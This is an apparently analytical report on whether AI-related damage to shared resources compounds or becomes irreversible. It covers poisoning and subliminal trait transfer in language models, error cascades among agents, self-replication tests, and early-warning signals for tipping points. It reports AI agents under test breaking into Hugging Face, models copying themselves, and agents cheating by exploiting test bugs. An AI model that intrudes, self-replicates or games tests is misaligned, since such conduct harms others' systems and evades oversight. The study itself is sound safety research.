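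Models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal and have it write lists of numbers. They remove everything but the numbers and train a "student" model on the lists. The student may then name the same animal as its favourite.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. One student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher primed to favour him, compared with 0.06 per cent after training on ordinary numbers. Students of another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's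 favourite animal.

Ordinary prose can also pass traits from one model to another trained on it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training a student model on a teacher's paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18 when the text contradicted it. A filter for suspicious content would therefore miss the problem. But the teacher and student were copies of the same model, and evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

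Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason to doubt that hidden traits spread this way through the web in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's parameters, as developers do when they first train a model on web text, instead of training a small add-on. The effect also depended heavily on using the same standing instructions in training and testing.

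Even under favourable conditions, the traits tend to fade. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 56 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21 per cent. After the initial drop, each generation kept on average about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate.

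That 90 per cent measures the strength of the trait and is not a reproduction number. One popular model's output can train many others, so the number of models with a trait could grow for a while even as the trait weakened. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the trait would disappear or level off. When they removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but they still found a trace of the preference when they took measurements inside the models. They did not test mixing the numbers with data from other sources, as would happen on the web.

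Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a model's traits get stronger over repeated rounds of training. In the experiments most like training on web text, where each model learned from documents its predecessor had written, traits got stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. The writing usually became less coherent in those runs, which would make the problem easier to notice. Traits grew reliably only when researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model, and the growth mostly stopped when each round started again from the original. This is a self-reinforcing loop, but it runs inside a company's training process, where the company can stop it.

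Conflict between site owners and AI developers could create another loop. Site owners who resent crawlers may block or poison them, which reduces the supply of good text for developers. If developers respond by collecting text more aggressively, they may provoke more resistance. Blocking is already common. Zhang and colleagues cite a count showing that more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Poisoning is much rarer, making up 4.6 per cent of the actions against AI discussed in Reddit communities devoted to debating AI. Nobody has measured whether one side's actions drive the other's. On the current evidence, data poisoning is a continuing attack on a commons, not a cascade.

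### Whether developers can clean it up

Blocking known sources is the simplest remedy. The TildeOpen developers removed websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. Blocking a site does not remove copies of its claims on other sites. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from the rest of a page, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to find text added later. Site owners could help by moderating comments and requiring people to log in.

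Older archives offer better protection, since a copy made before someone planted the poison cannot contain it. The archive must store the text itself, because a list of addresses has the same weakness as the image collections Carlini studied. An old archive can still be poisoned. If someone planted a backdoor unnoticed in 2022, an archive from 2023 may include it.

Developers can replace a poisoned model, and they may also be able to repair it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, although the speed varied with how they had introduced the poison. For subliminal traits, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detected and blocked transfer in the paper's experiments without making the model worse at its task. But developers first need a reason to look for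 a problem, and a backdoored model can do as well as a clean one on ordinary tests. They also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers can in principle undo this damage by discarding poisoned pages and training again, but it could become irreversible in practice where clean text is scarce. Graf and colleagues warn that poisoners may find it easier to saturate the web in less widely used languages. A developer working in English can discard millions of doubtful pages and still have plenty left, but in a language with little text online, discarding doubtful pages could leave too little to train a good model. Speakers of the language would then have to write new text to replace what was lost.

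## Whether errors by AI agents spread and outlast the task

An AI agent can damage shared systems without anyone intending harm. It can edit files, send messages, and use other tools, so its mistakes can change things outside the conversation. Errors can compound as an agent works through a long task, and a false claim can spread from one agent to others. After the agents have stopped, the effects can remain in systems that other people use. Only these lasting effects damage a commons, but compounding and spread influence their size.

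### Errors that compound within one agent

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 90 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how long a task an agent can manage. If p is the reliability of each step, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

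ln s / ln p

If steps succeed or fail independently and a single failure fails the task, an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the figure is 693 steps. For a 99 per cent chance of success, the limits fall to one step and ten steps respectively. An agent that completes long tasks half the time may therefore be dependable only on very short ones.

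The formula assumes that the chance of error never changes and that agents never recover from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

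The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

Each error makes the next more likely, but this loop is easy to break. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that answered immediately, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues also found the loop in more realistic tests of agents. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the loop may matter less than it did in 2025, though the evidence that reasoning removes it comes from one family of models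 on one simple task.

Agents sometimes recover from mistakes. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators labelled every step of 2,620 runs as correct or incorrect. Agents writing software often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the software environment exposed the problem. When agents operated a computer as a person would, they noticed their errors but lacked such feedback and stayed stuck. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked ahead and compared whole sequences of steps recovered consistently.

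Some mistakes produce no feedback. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small early error, such as leaving a filter out of a database query, and then build on the result as if it were correct. The finished work can be internally consistent and still be wrong. Such an error is more likely to enter a shared system than an obvious failure is, because nobody has a reason to reject it.

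### Whether long tasks get riskier as they go on

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks.

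The rule predicts that the task length at which an AI agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found a ratio of only a sixth to a quarter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord withdrew the rule in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis persuaded him that the risk of failure falls as a task continues.

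That conclusion may also be premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether risk falls within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds on about 72 per cent of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, the agent would then succeed on only about 4 per cent of ten-hour tasks. Instead it succeeds on 25 per cent, nearly all from the easier group, so the risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

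Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs of the same task gives tentative evidence that the risk may rise within a task, but it depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. For METR's newer set of tasks, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

Repeated runs show that failures are far from independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six results would match on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Running an agent again, or asking a copy of it to check the work, may therefore miss many of its mistakes.

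Agents can now attempt much longer tasks. METR (2026) estimated in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), compared with about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The newer estimate counts cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test, as failure, and counting it as success raises the figure above 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust, and its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. More capable models have appeared since June.

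Under Ord's original rule, an agent with a half-life of 11.3 hours would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks that take a human about ten minutes or less. Ord now expects the true limit to be shorter, but he regards it as very uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths that differ twentyfold at 99 per cent reliability.

Errors by an AI agent do no lasting harm, however quickly they compound, if the agent works on a copy of the files and someone discards the copy. They affect other people only if they spread beyond the agent's workspace.

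### How a false claim spreads through a team

One way out is through other agents. Developers often run agents in teams, in which one agent's output becomes part of another's input. The reproduction number of a false claim is then

readers × chance of adoption × chance that nobody corrects it

Suppose four agents read a false claim each time an agent passes it on, each reader adopts it with a probability of 40 per cent, and nobody corrects it. Each agent that holds the claim then passes it to 1.6 others on average, so the claim tends to spread. About 23 per cent of such claims still die out by chance, often because none of the first four readers adopts them. A check that catches half the claims before agents pass them on reduces the average to 0.8. Five agents on average then come to hold a claim, including the one that made it.

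That calculation assumes the check is equally likely to catch any false claim. If the checker shares the agents' blind spots, it might always catch one half of the false claims and always miss the other half. The average would still be 0.8, but the missed claims would spread at 1.6, as if there were no check.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular software frameworks for running teams of agents. They added a plausible but outdated notice to the first agent's instructions, saying that a data source had changed, then tracked how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did. Having some agents review the others' work did not reliably stop the spread.

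However, developers train agents to follow their instructions, so this experiment may be better evidence of how teams handle a bad instruction than of how they handle an ordinary mistake. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message, it corrupted the final result in at most about 12 per cent of runs in nearly every setting, but in 47 per cent of runs in one setting. Claims disguised to look trustworthy succeeded much more often, but those were attacks rather than accidents.

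How far a claim spread also depended on which agent it started with. In LangGraph, a framework in which a supervisor agent coordinates several workers, a claim that started with the supervisor reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker had an infection rate of only 9.7 per cent.

Xie and colleagues model the spread as an epidemic. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each reader with probability β and drops it with probability δ. The number of agents holding the claim grows at first if βρ exceeds δ, where ρ measures how densely the team is connected. For five agents that all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. An agent keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average, so βρ/δ is a reproduction number.

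For teams whose agents all communicate directly, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 for adopting the claim and δ = 0.025 for dropping it. A team of five would then have a reproduction number of about 59, mainly because agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it. Even if every agent dropped it after one round, the number would be 1.48, so correction after the fact could not contain the claim unless agents also became less likely to adopt it. Xie and colleagues regard their criterion as a rough guide to early growth, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

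They also argue that late correction is harder. Stopping a claim at the second step left one round of corrupted work, while stopping it at the sixth left an average of 3.9 rounds. But corrupted work would build up with delay in any case, so this difference does not show that late correction fails and is not evidence of hysteresis.

The proposed defence traces each claim to its source, checks the claim and blocks it if it is false. It kept the planted claim out of the final result in 89 to 94 per cent of runs, depending on how strictly it checked. A version that detected false claims but did not block them succeeded in 3.1 per cent of runs, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. A check therefore reduces the reproduction number only if it can stop a claim from being passed on.

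### Teams that weaken errors

In other experiments, false claims weakened as they passed from agent to agent. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6 per cent of these claims and amplified 7.3 per cent.

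Part of this improvement may come from the order of the models. The reported averages imply that the worst-scoring model, GPT-5.3, always answered first and the best-scoring, Llama-3-70B, always answered third. A later answer could contain fewer unsupported claims only because a different model wrote it. Some of the correction is probably real, since a model revising its own answer also scored 0.37, compared with 0.42 for an unrevised answer. The chains also lost some true information, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent over three agents.

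The most harmful errors may be those in input that all the agents share, which don't need to spread from one agent to another. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared giving an error to one agent with placing the same kind of error in the shared input. They tested three models in six types of team. Accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when they all did. In one team whose members all exchanged messages, the shared error cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent.

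That loss can happen without a cascade, because each agent can make the mistake without copying another. Agents that start from the same false information are also less likely to correct one another. The finding suggests that a single error in a widely used reference could do more harm than an error that spreads within one team.

A false claim in a closed team of ten agents can reach at most ten, whatever its reproduction number. It stops spreading when the task ends, unless an agent has stored it where others will use it.

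### What remains after the task

An AI agent can do lasting damage by altering records. Suppose an agent wrongly changes 50 roads on a public map that anyone can edit, and nobody notices for a month. If people make 1,000 legitimate edits a day, restoring a month-old copy would also erase 30,000 of those edits. If the map has a log of who changed what, volunteers can reverse just the 50 bad edits. But delivery companies that copied the map before the repair will keep the errors until they update their copies.

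Code can be harder to repair because programmers build on it. Many programs reuse the same packages of code, called shared libraries, so a flaw in one library can enter thousands of products. In December 2021, a flaw written by people became public in Log4j, a library that records what a program is doing. Log4j's volunteer maintainers released a fix within days, but vulnerable copies remained in use for years, often inside other software whose owners did not know it contained Log4j. An AI agent that contributes faulty code to a popular library could cause the same problem.

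Leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are usually easy to cancel and replace. But if someone has already used them to copy private records, the loss of secrecy is irreversible. That loss does not spread to other systems unless the stolen records contain keys to them.

False notes in shared memory come closest to a self-reinforcing loop. Some agents save notes for later agents, which may rely on a false note and then write another that appears to confirm it. Suppose agents read each false note four times a day, 5 per cent of those readings lead to another false note, and each note lasts ten days. Each false note then leads to 4 × 0.05 × 10 = 2 more on average, which is its reproduction number. Deleting notes after four days would reduce this number to 0.8, so the false notes would gradually disappear.

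These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an error can outlast the agents that made it. Deleting the whole memory would end the loop but also erase the accurate notes. The damage affects a commons only if many organisations share the memory and none controls it.

### A crash that reversed and a worm that did not

The speed of a cascade is a poor guide to how long its damage lasts. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, at its lowest. Automated selling pushed prices down, which led other traders to sell or withdraw. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Yet prices regained most of the sudden loss within the hour, after a five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract.

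The market as a whole recovered because the cascade had not changed the companies' factories or earnings, so buyers had good reason to return once they saw the prices. The exchanges also had complete records of the trades and the authority to cancel the most extreme ones. Investors who had sold at bad but less extreme prices still lost money.

The computer worm Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. The month before, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, but many owners had not installed it. Security companies and internet authorities worked together to cut the worm off from its controllers, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected a decade later.

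Neglected machines help to explain why worms survive. If each infected computer infects 0.3 others a month and every owner removes the worm after a month, the reproduction number is 0.3 and the worm soon dies out. If 5 per cent of owners instead take five years, the average infection lasts almost four months and the reproduction number rises to about 1.2, even though the other 95 per cent still remove the worm within a month. Eradicating the worm therefore depends on reaching the few owners who neglect their machines.

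The owner of an infected machine can remove a worm like Conficker from it, so the infection is not strictly irreversible. The infection as a whole can still be irreversible in practice, because nobody has access to all the infected machines or the authority to repair them.

### Whether AI programs could persist in the same way

To persist, an AI program that copied itself would need a computer able to run it, a supply of computing power and a way to survive attempts at removal. Tests of copying alone therefore provide little evidence about persistence. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two publicly downloadable models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had given them suitable tools and access to their own files in a test environment.

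In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested more of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 categories. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the tasks in 15 of the categories when it had ten attempts at each task. Models could rent computing power from simulated providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AI models have improved greatly since then, so current models may not have these weaknesses. Neither test measured how long a copy would survive while people were trying to remove it.

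In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week. A delay that long would matter greatly if a program could copy itself, because one copy would become 128 in a week if the number doubled every day.

Hardware is the clearest limit on such growth. The Conficker worm was well under a megabyte and could run unnoticed on an ordinary computer. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even compressed to 35 gigabytes, it is too large for most home computers to run at a useful speed. Suitable machines are expensive, and their owners are more likely to notice unauthorized use than the owners of forgotten office computers are. This protection will weaken as smaller models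 become more capable.

A small program could avoid the hardware problem by sending its requests to a model on a company's servers. It would then be as easy to copy as an ordinary worm, but the company could cut off its access. A program running a downloaded model has no such central point of control. It would still have to pay for enough computing power or take it without permission, and each copy would have to produce at least one replacement before someone shut it down.

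An AI program could be harder to remove than Conficker because it could adapt. When defenders closed one route, it might find another without waiting for a person to write an update. Defenders can also use AI to find infected machines and repair the flaws that let the program in. Whether the program persisted would therefore depend on which side could act faster on the worst-maintained machines, and tests in isolated environments cannot determine that.

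### Applying the four questions

Public code, openly editable records and memories shared between organisations are shared stocks, unlike a single agent's workspace or a team's conversation. In principle, someone could measure the fraction of each that agents have corrupted. Self-copying programs would damage a different commons, the pool of connected computers that people can safely use. Its condition could be measured by the fraction of machines infected.

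Experiments support the loops inside an agent or a team, but these loops stop when the session or task ends. False notes and self-copying programs could plausibly keep reproducing, but the experiments described here do not measure their reproduction numbers outside a test environment. Faulty code usually spreads because people choose to install the library that contains it, so its growth has an outside cause.

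False notes spread when their reproduction number, the average number of new false notes each one produces, is above 1. There is no hysteresis in the simple case, but there could be if false notes entered the reference material that checkers use. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.6 without checks. If checkers catch half of all false notes when their references are clean, it falls to 0.8. If they catch only a quarter when the references are contaminated, it is 1.2. A small outbreak would then die out, while one large enough to contaminate the references could sustain itself under the same rules.

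People can undo most of this damage, except the disclosure of secrets, if they know what the agents changed and have the authority to reverse it. Faulty code and self-copying programs could be impossible to remove in practice once they reach machines that nobody maintains, even if repairing any one machine takes only minutes.

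## Whether a threshold can be seen before it is crossed

Nobody knows whether there is a threshold for AI text on the web, for public knowledge or for the shared memories of AI agents, or where it would lie. The condition of a shared resource may give little warning, since a lake can look clear until shortly before it suddenly turns murky. How quickly a system recovers from small shocks may be a better guide.

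### Why recovery slows

After a storm washes a little extra phosphorus into a clear lake, the lake recovers because it loses phosphorus faster than the sediment returns it. Near the threshold the two rates almost cancel, so the lake recovers more slowly, which ecologists call critical slowing down. In the lake with b = 0.6, half of a small addition of phosphorus disappears in about 4 units of time at an inflow of 0.090, but takes about 12 at an inflow of 0.1.

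Researchers can rarely shock a whole ecosystem to time its recovery, but weather and chance disturb it constantly. In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed looking for slowing in the resulting fluctuations. Suppose someone measures a system at regular intervals, and a share ρ of any departure from its normal level remains at the next measurement. Random shocks with variance σ² arrive in between, so

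next departure = ρ × current departure + new shock

The two terms on the right are independent, so their variances add, and multiplying a departure by ρ multiplies its variance by ρ². If V is the long-run variance, then V = ρ²V + σ², which gives

variance = σ²/(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. If slower recovery raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², even though the shocks stay the same size.

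The same signs can appear without a point of no return, as Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge. The lake with b = 0.7 recovers halfway from a small shock in under 3 units of time when phosphorus is at 0.24, but takes about 14 when it is at 0.58. Yet this lake has no threshold, and its changes are fully reversible. Slower recovery therefore suggests that a little more pressure could have a large effect, but not that the effect would be permanent.

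### Warnings in yeast and in a lake

The cleanest test used yeast cells, which break down sucrose outside their walls and live partly on sugar their neighbours release, so a sparse population can die out where a dense one thrives. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), Dai, Vorselen and colleagues moved a small fraction of each population into fresh food every day and discarded the rest. When they moved 1 cell in 250, the populations always survived. Between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,600, survival depended on a population's starting density. At higher dilutions, every population collapsed.

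After locating the threshold, the researchers tracked at least 46 populations over five days to see how fluctuations in density changed as dilution increased. Close to the threshold, the fluctuations had grown more than fourfold relative to average density, and they stayed correlated for more than a week, up from under two days. They began to grow at a dilution of about 1 in 1,000, well before the threshold. A day of salty food also killed populations at higher dilutions, while those at low dilutions recovered.

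This is strong evidence that the theory works in living things. But the warning came from comparing dozens of near-identical populations, each kept under constant conditions, and the same comparison can't be made for the web because there is only one.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which also held 39 adult largemouth bass, their predators. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then bred. By late summer 2010, small fish were as scarce as in a nearby unaltered lake that bass already dominated. Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll every five minutes. During parts of 2009 and 2010, chlorophyll in the altered lake varied much more than in the other and almost stopped recovering from small disturbances. These signs appeared more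 than a year before the food web had finished changing.

Carpenter and colleagues say the warning signs appeared while the change was already under way, and they did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it, so the year of warning may not have come before the point of no return. They also describe their conditions as ideal, because they applied the pressure slowly, measured often and had an undisturbed lake for comparison.

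### Collapses that give no warning

A large enough shock can push a system over a threshold that was still far away, without its recovery slowing first. Rapidly increasing pressure can have a similar effect. If the inflow to the lake with b = 0.6 rose from 0.090 to 0.11 within five units of time, it would pass the threshold before the lake's slower recovery could be observed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) lists both among the reasons that warnings fail. Pressure from AI can change just as abruptly, for instance when a company releases a much better model.

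Some systems give the opposite signal. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus and Watson (2019) show that recovery may get faster as a transition approaches if changing conditions narrow the range of states from which a system can recover. Variance and autocorrelation then fall.

*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) argues that model collapse comes without warning because variety disappears in a sudden jump, but its own equations suggest otherwise. In them, each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output plus a share β of outside data. A small departure from full variety is multiplied each generation by (1 − β)/T, where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choice less predictable as it rises. Collapse begins when this factor exceeds 1.

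The factor plays the same role as ρ in the variance formula. At a temperature of 1, cutting the share of outside data from 50 to 10 per cent raises the factor from 0.5 to 0.9, so departures fade much more slowly even though nothing has collapsed. A sudden jump can still be preceded by a warning. The lake also flips suddenly, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain why recovery slows before that kind of flip. Truong and Truong also report hysteresis in a small neural network, but its vocabulary had only 50 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about real language models.

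### Why past collapses flatter the method

Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate shifts it examined. The researchers had chosen the periods they studied because a shift followed, so the result doesn't show that rising autocorrelation reliably predicts a shift.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so no change in conditions was pushing the population towards collapse, but in 266 runs it collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in otherwise identical runs. A population must take several steps in the same direction to collapse by chance, and such a streak resembles the slow recovery that these warning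 signals are meant to detect. Anyone who tested the signals only on the collapses would count these false alarms as successes.

A larger share of warnings are false when few communities are close to a threshold. Suppose 5 of 100 online communities are close to one, and a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. A researcher who studies only those five will see the sign in four. Someone who monitors all 100 will get 23 warnings, of which 19 are false.

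In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) avoided this bias by including lakes that had not flipped. They examined long records of plankton from nine lakes and judged that only four of the 18 plankton communities had crossed the kind of threshold the theory describes. Most indicators did no better than chance. On yearly data, with a median of 17 values, the classic method was right 29 per cent of the time, though the uncertainty range of 14 to 51 per cent just includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. One version of a machine-learning model detected about 90 per cent of the real transitions, but it also gave false warnings for at least 80 per cent of the communities that were not approaching a transition.

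### How often ecologists find thresholds

In 2020 a group of ecologists looked for thresholds in 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing, drawn from 36 collections of field results. In 23 collections, the response changed as the pressure increased. If thresholds were common, the responses should also have become more varied once the pressure was high enough to tip some ecosystems, and fallen into distinct groups. Only three collections showed a change in variability that fitted a threshold, and none showed distinct groups.

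The ecologists then tried their tests on artificial data that did contain thresholds, and the tests usually missed them when the data had a moderate amount of random variation. Critics of the study added that different ecosystems tip at different levels of pressure, so pooling their results can hide thresholds that are obvious in a single lake. They also argued that merely knowing a threshold might exist can make people more cautious and more willing to cooperate.

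The original group replied that a list of known thresholds is weak evidence of how common thresholds are, because researchers seldom publish a study to report that they found none. They also warned that limits tend to become targets. When scientists recommend a range for a fishing quota, for example, governments usually choose the upper end.

A failed search is strong evidence against a threshold only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a commons has a threshold, and the test for it gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the test detects real thresholds 90 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to about 10 per cent. If it detects them only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 42 per cent. Most of the ecological searches look like the weaker test. Their negative results are good evidence against assuming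 that every commons has a threshold people can find and manage, but they do little to show that a particular commons has none.

### What to monitor for AI

Four kinds of data would be useful for the AI cases, though they measure different things.

| Measurement | What it tracks | Possible sign of an approaching threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new web pages written by AI | Pressure on the web | None by itself |
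| Volunteer contributions | Renewal of public knowledge | Slower recovery after an interruption |
| Size of review backlogs | Spare checking capacity | Surges take longer to clear |
| False claims that agents adopt from one another | Spread of errors | Reproduction number rises towards 1 |

Backlogs are the easiest sign to interpret. Suppose volunteers can assess 50 reports a week and a surge brings 50 extra. If 40 reports normally arrive each week, the volunteers clear the extra reports in five weeks. At 45 a week they need ten weeks, and at 49 they need almost a year. The queue might be empty before the surge in all three cases, so its length in a normal week would not show how little spare capacity was left.

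When false claims spread among agents, the average outbreak gets larger as the reproduction number approaches 1, as with satellite breakups. A growing number of medium-sized outbreaks could therefore show that the threshold is near before any outbreak gets out of control.

The share of AI text is the best-known series and the least suitable for this purpose. It measures pressure, not the condition of the web, and the record is short. The Pew Research Center's figures for .com sites amount to about a dozen half-yearly values. A test for rising autocorrelation would have to compare the first six with the last six. The standard error of an autocorrelation estimated from n values is roughly

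√[(1 − ρ²)/n]

If ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the standard errors for the two halves would be about 0.35 and 0.18, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.40, as large as the rise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 46 values in each half. Collecting them would take about 46 years with half-yearly figures but less than two years with weekly ones.

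Before a threshold, slower recovery from disturbances can raise autocorrelation, but this rise can be hard to detect. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) found a clear rise when it averaged 10,000 simulated runs, but autocorrelation varied so much within a single run that the trend was hard to interpret. Measuring too rarely can also hide the slowing completely. If 90 per cent of a disturbance remains after one week, only about 6 per cent remains after 26, so half-yearly values would look almost unrelated.

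### Measuring recovery directly

Researchers can disturb a small part of a system and time its recovery instead of waiting for years of data. Scheffer and colleagues note that the disturbance can be too small to risk a collapse, and that in some models a local test is enough to show how close the whole system is to a threshold. Planting errors in a public encyclopaedia to time how quickly volunteers correct them would damage the commons that the test was meant to protect. In that case, researchers would do better to study interruptions that happen anyway, such as a website going offline.

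A shared memory for AI agents is easier to test, because organisations that use one can copy it. They could make 30 isolated copies and plant 20 harmless false notes in each, such as the wrong opening hours for an imaginary office. Agents would then do ordinary work in the copies, and each day researchers would count the planted notes and any new notes based on them. The agents would read each note an average of twice a day in ten copies, three times in another ten, and four times in the last ten.

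Suppose that 5 per cent of readings of a false note lead to another false note, and that notes last four days on average. If each note is read twice a day, each false note produces 0.1 new ones daily while 25 per cent of the existing ones disappear, so the number of false notes falls at a rate of 15 per cent a day and halves in about five days. With three readings a day it falls at 10 per cent a day and halves in seven days, and with four it falls at 5 per cent and halves in 14. A straight line through the three rates reaches zero at five readings a day, which is the threshold. The researchers would have located it without crossing it, and without knowing in advance how often agents copy false notes or how long the notes last.

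The memory could recover from 20 false notes but not from 500 if the larger number also contaminated the references that checkers rely on. Small doses would miss this danger, so the organisations should give some copies larger and larger doses until one fails to recover. A collapse in one copy would do no harm because the copies are isolated. The organisations would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model their agents run on, because a new model might copy false notes more readily.

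## What irreversibility implies for acting early

When damage might be permanent, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison undervalues waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made this argument in 1974 about decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but once it has built, it cannot get the valley back. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it has a reason to wait even when building looks slightly better on average. The option value is what it gains by keeping the choice open.

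### A worked case

Suppose a new AI system would bring society a benefit of 10 in its first year. After that it brings another 50 if it is harmless, which has a probability of 80 per cent, or a loss of 200 if it does irreversible harm. Deploying it now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 10

on average, which is better than never deploying it. But if a year's delay would reveal whether the system is harmful, society could give up the first year's 10, deploy only a harmless system and gain 0.8 × 50 = 40.

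Waiting is so valuable here because the harm is irreversible and people learn something during the year. The table shows what happens if they learn nothing, or if they could stop the harm at a cost of 20.

| | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irreversible harm, waiting reveals it | 10 | 40 |
| Irreversible harm, waiting reveals nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Harm costs 20 to stop, waiting reveals it | 46 | 40 |
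| Harm costs 20 to stop, waiting reveals nothing | 46 | 36 |

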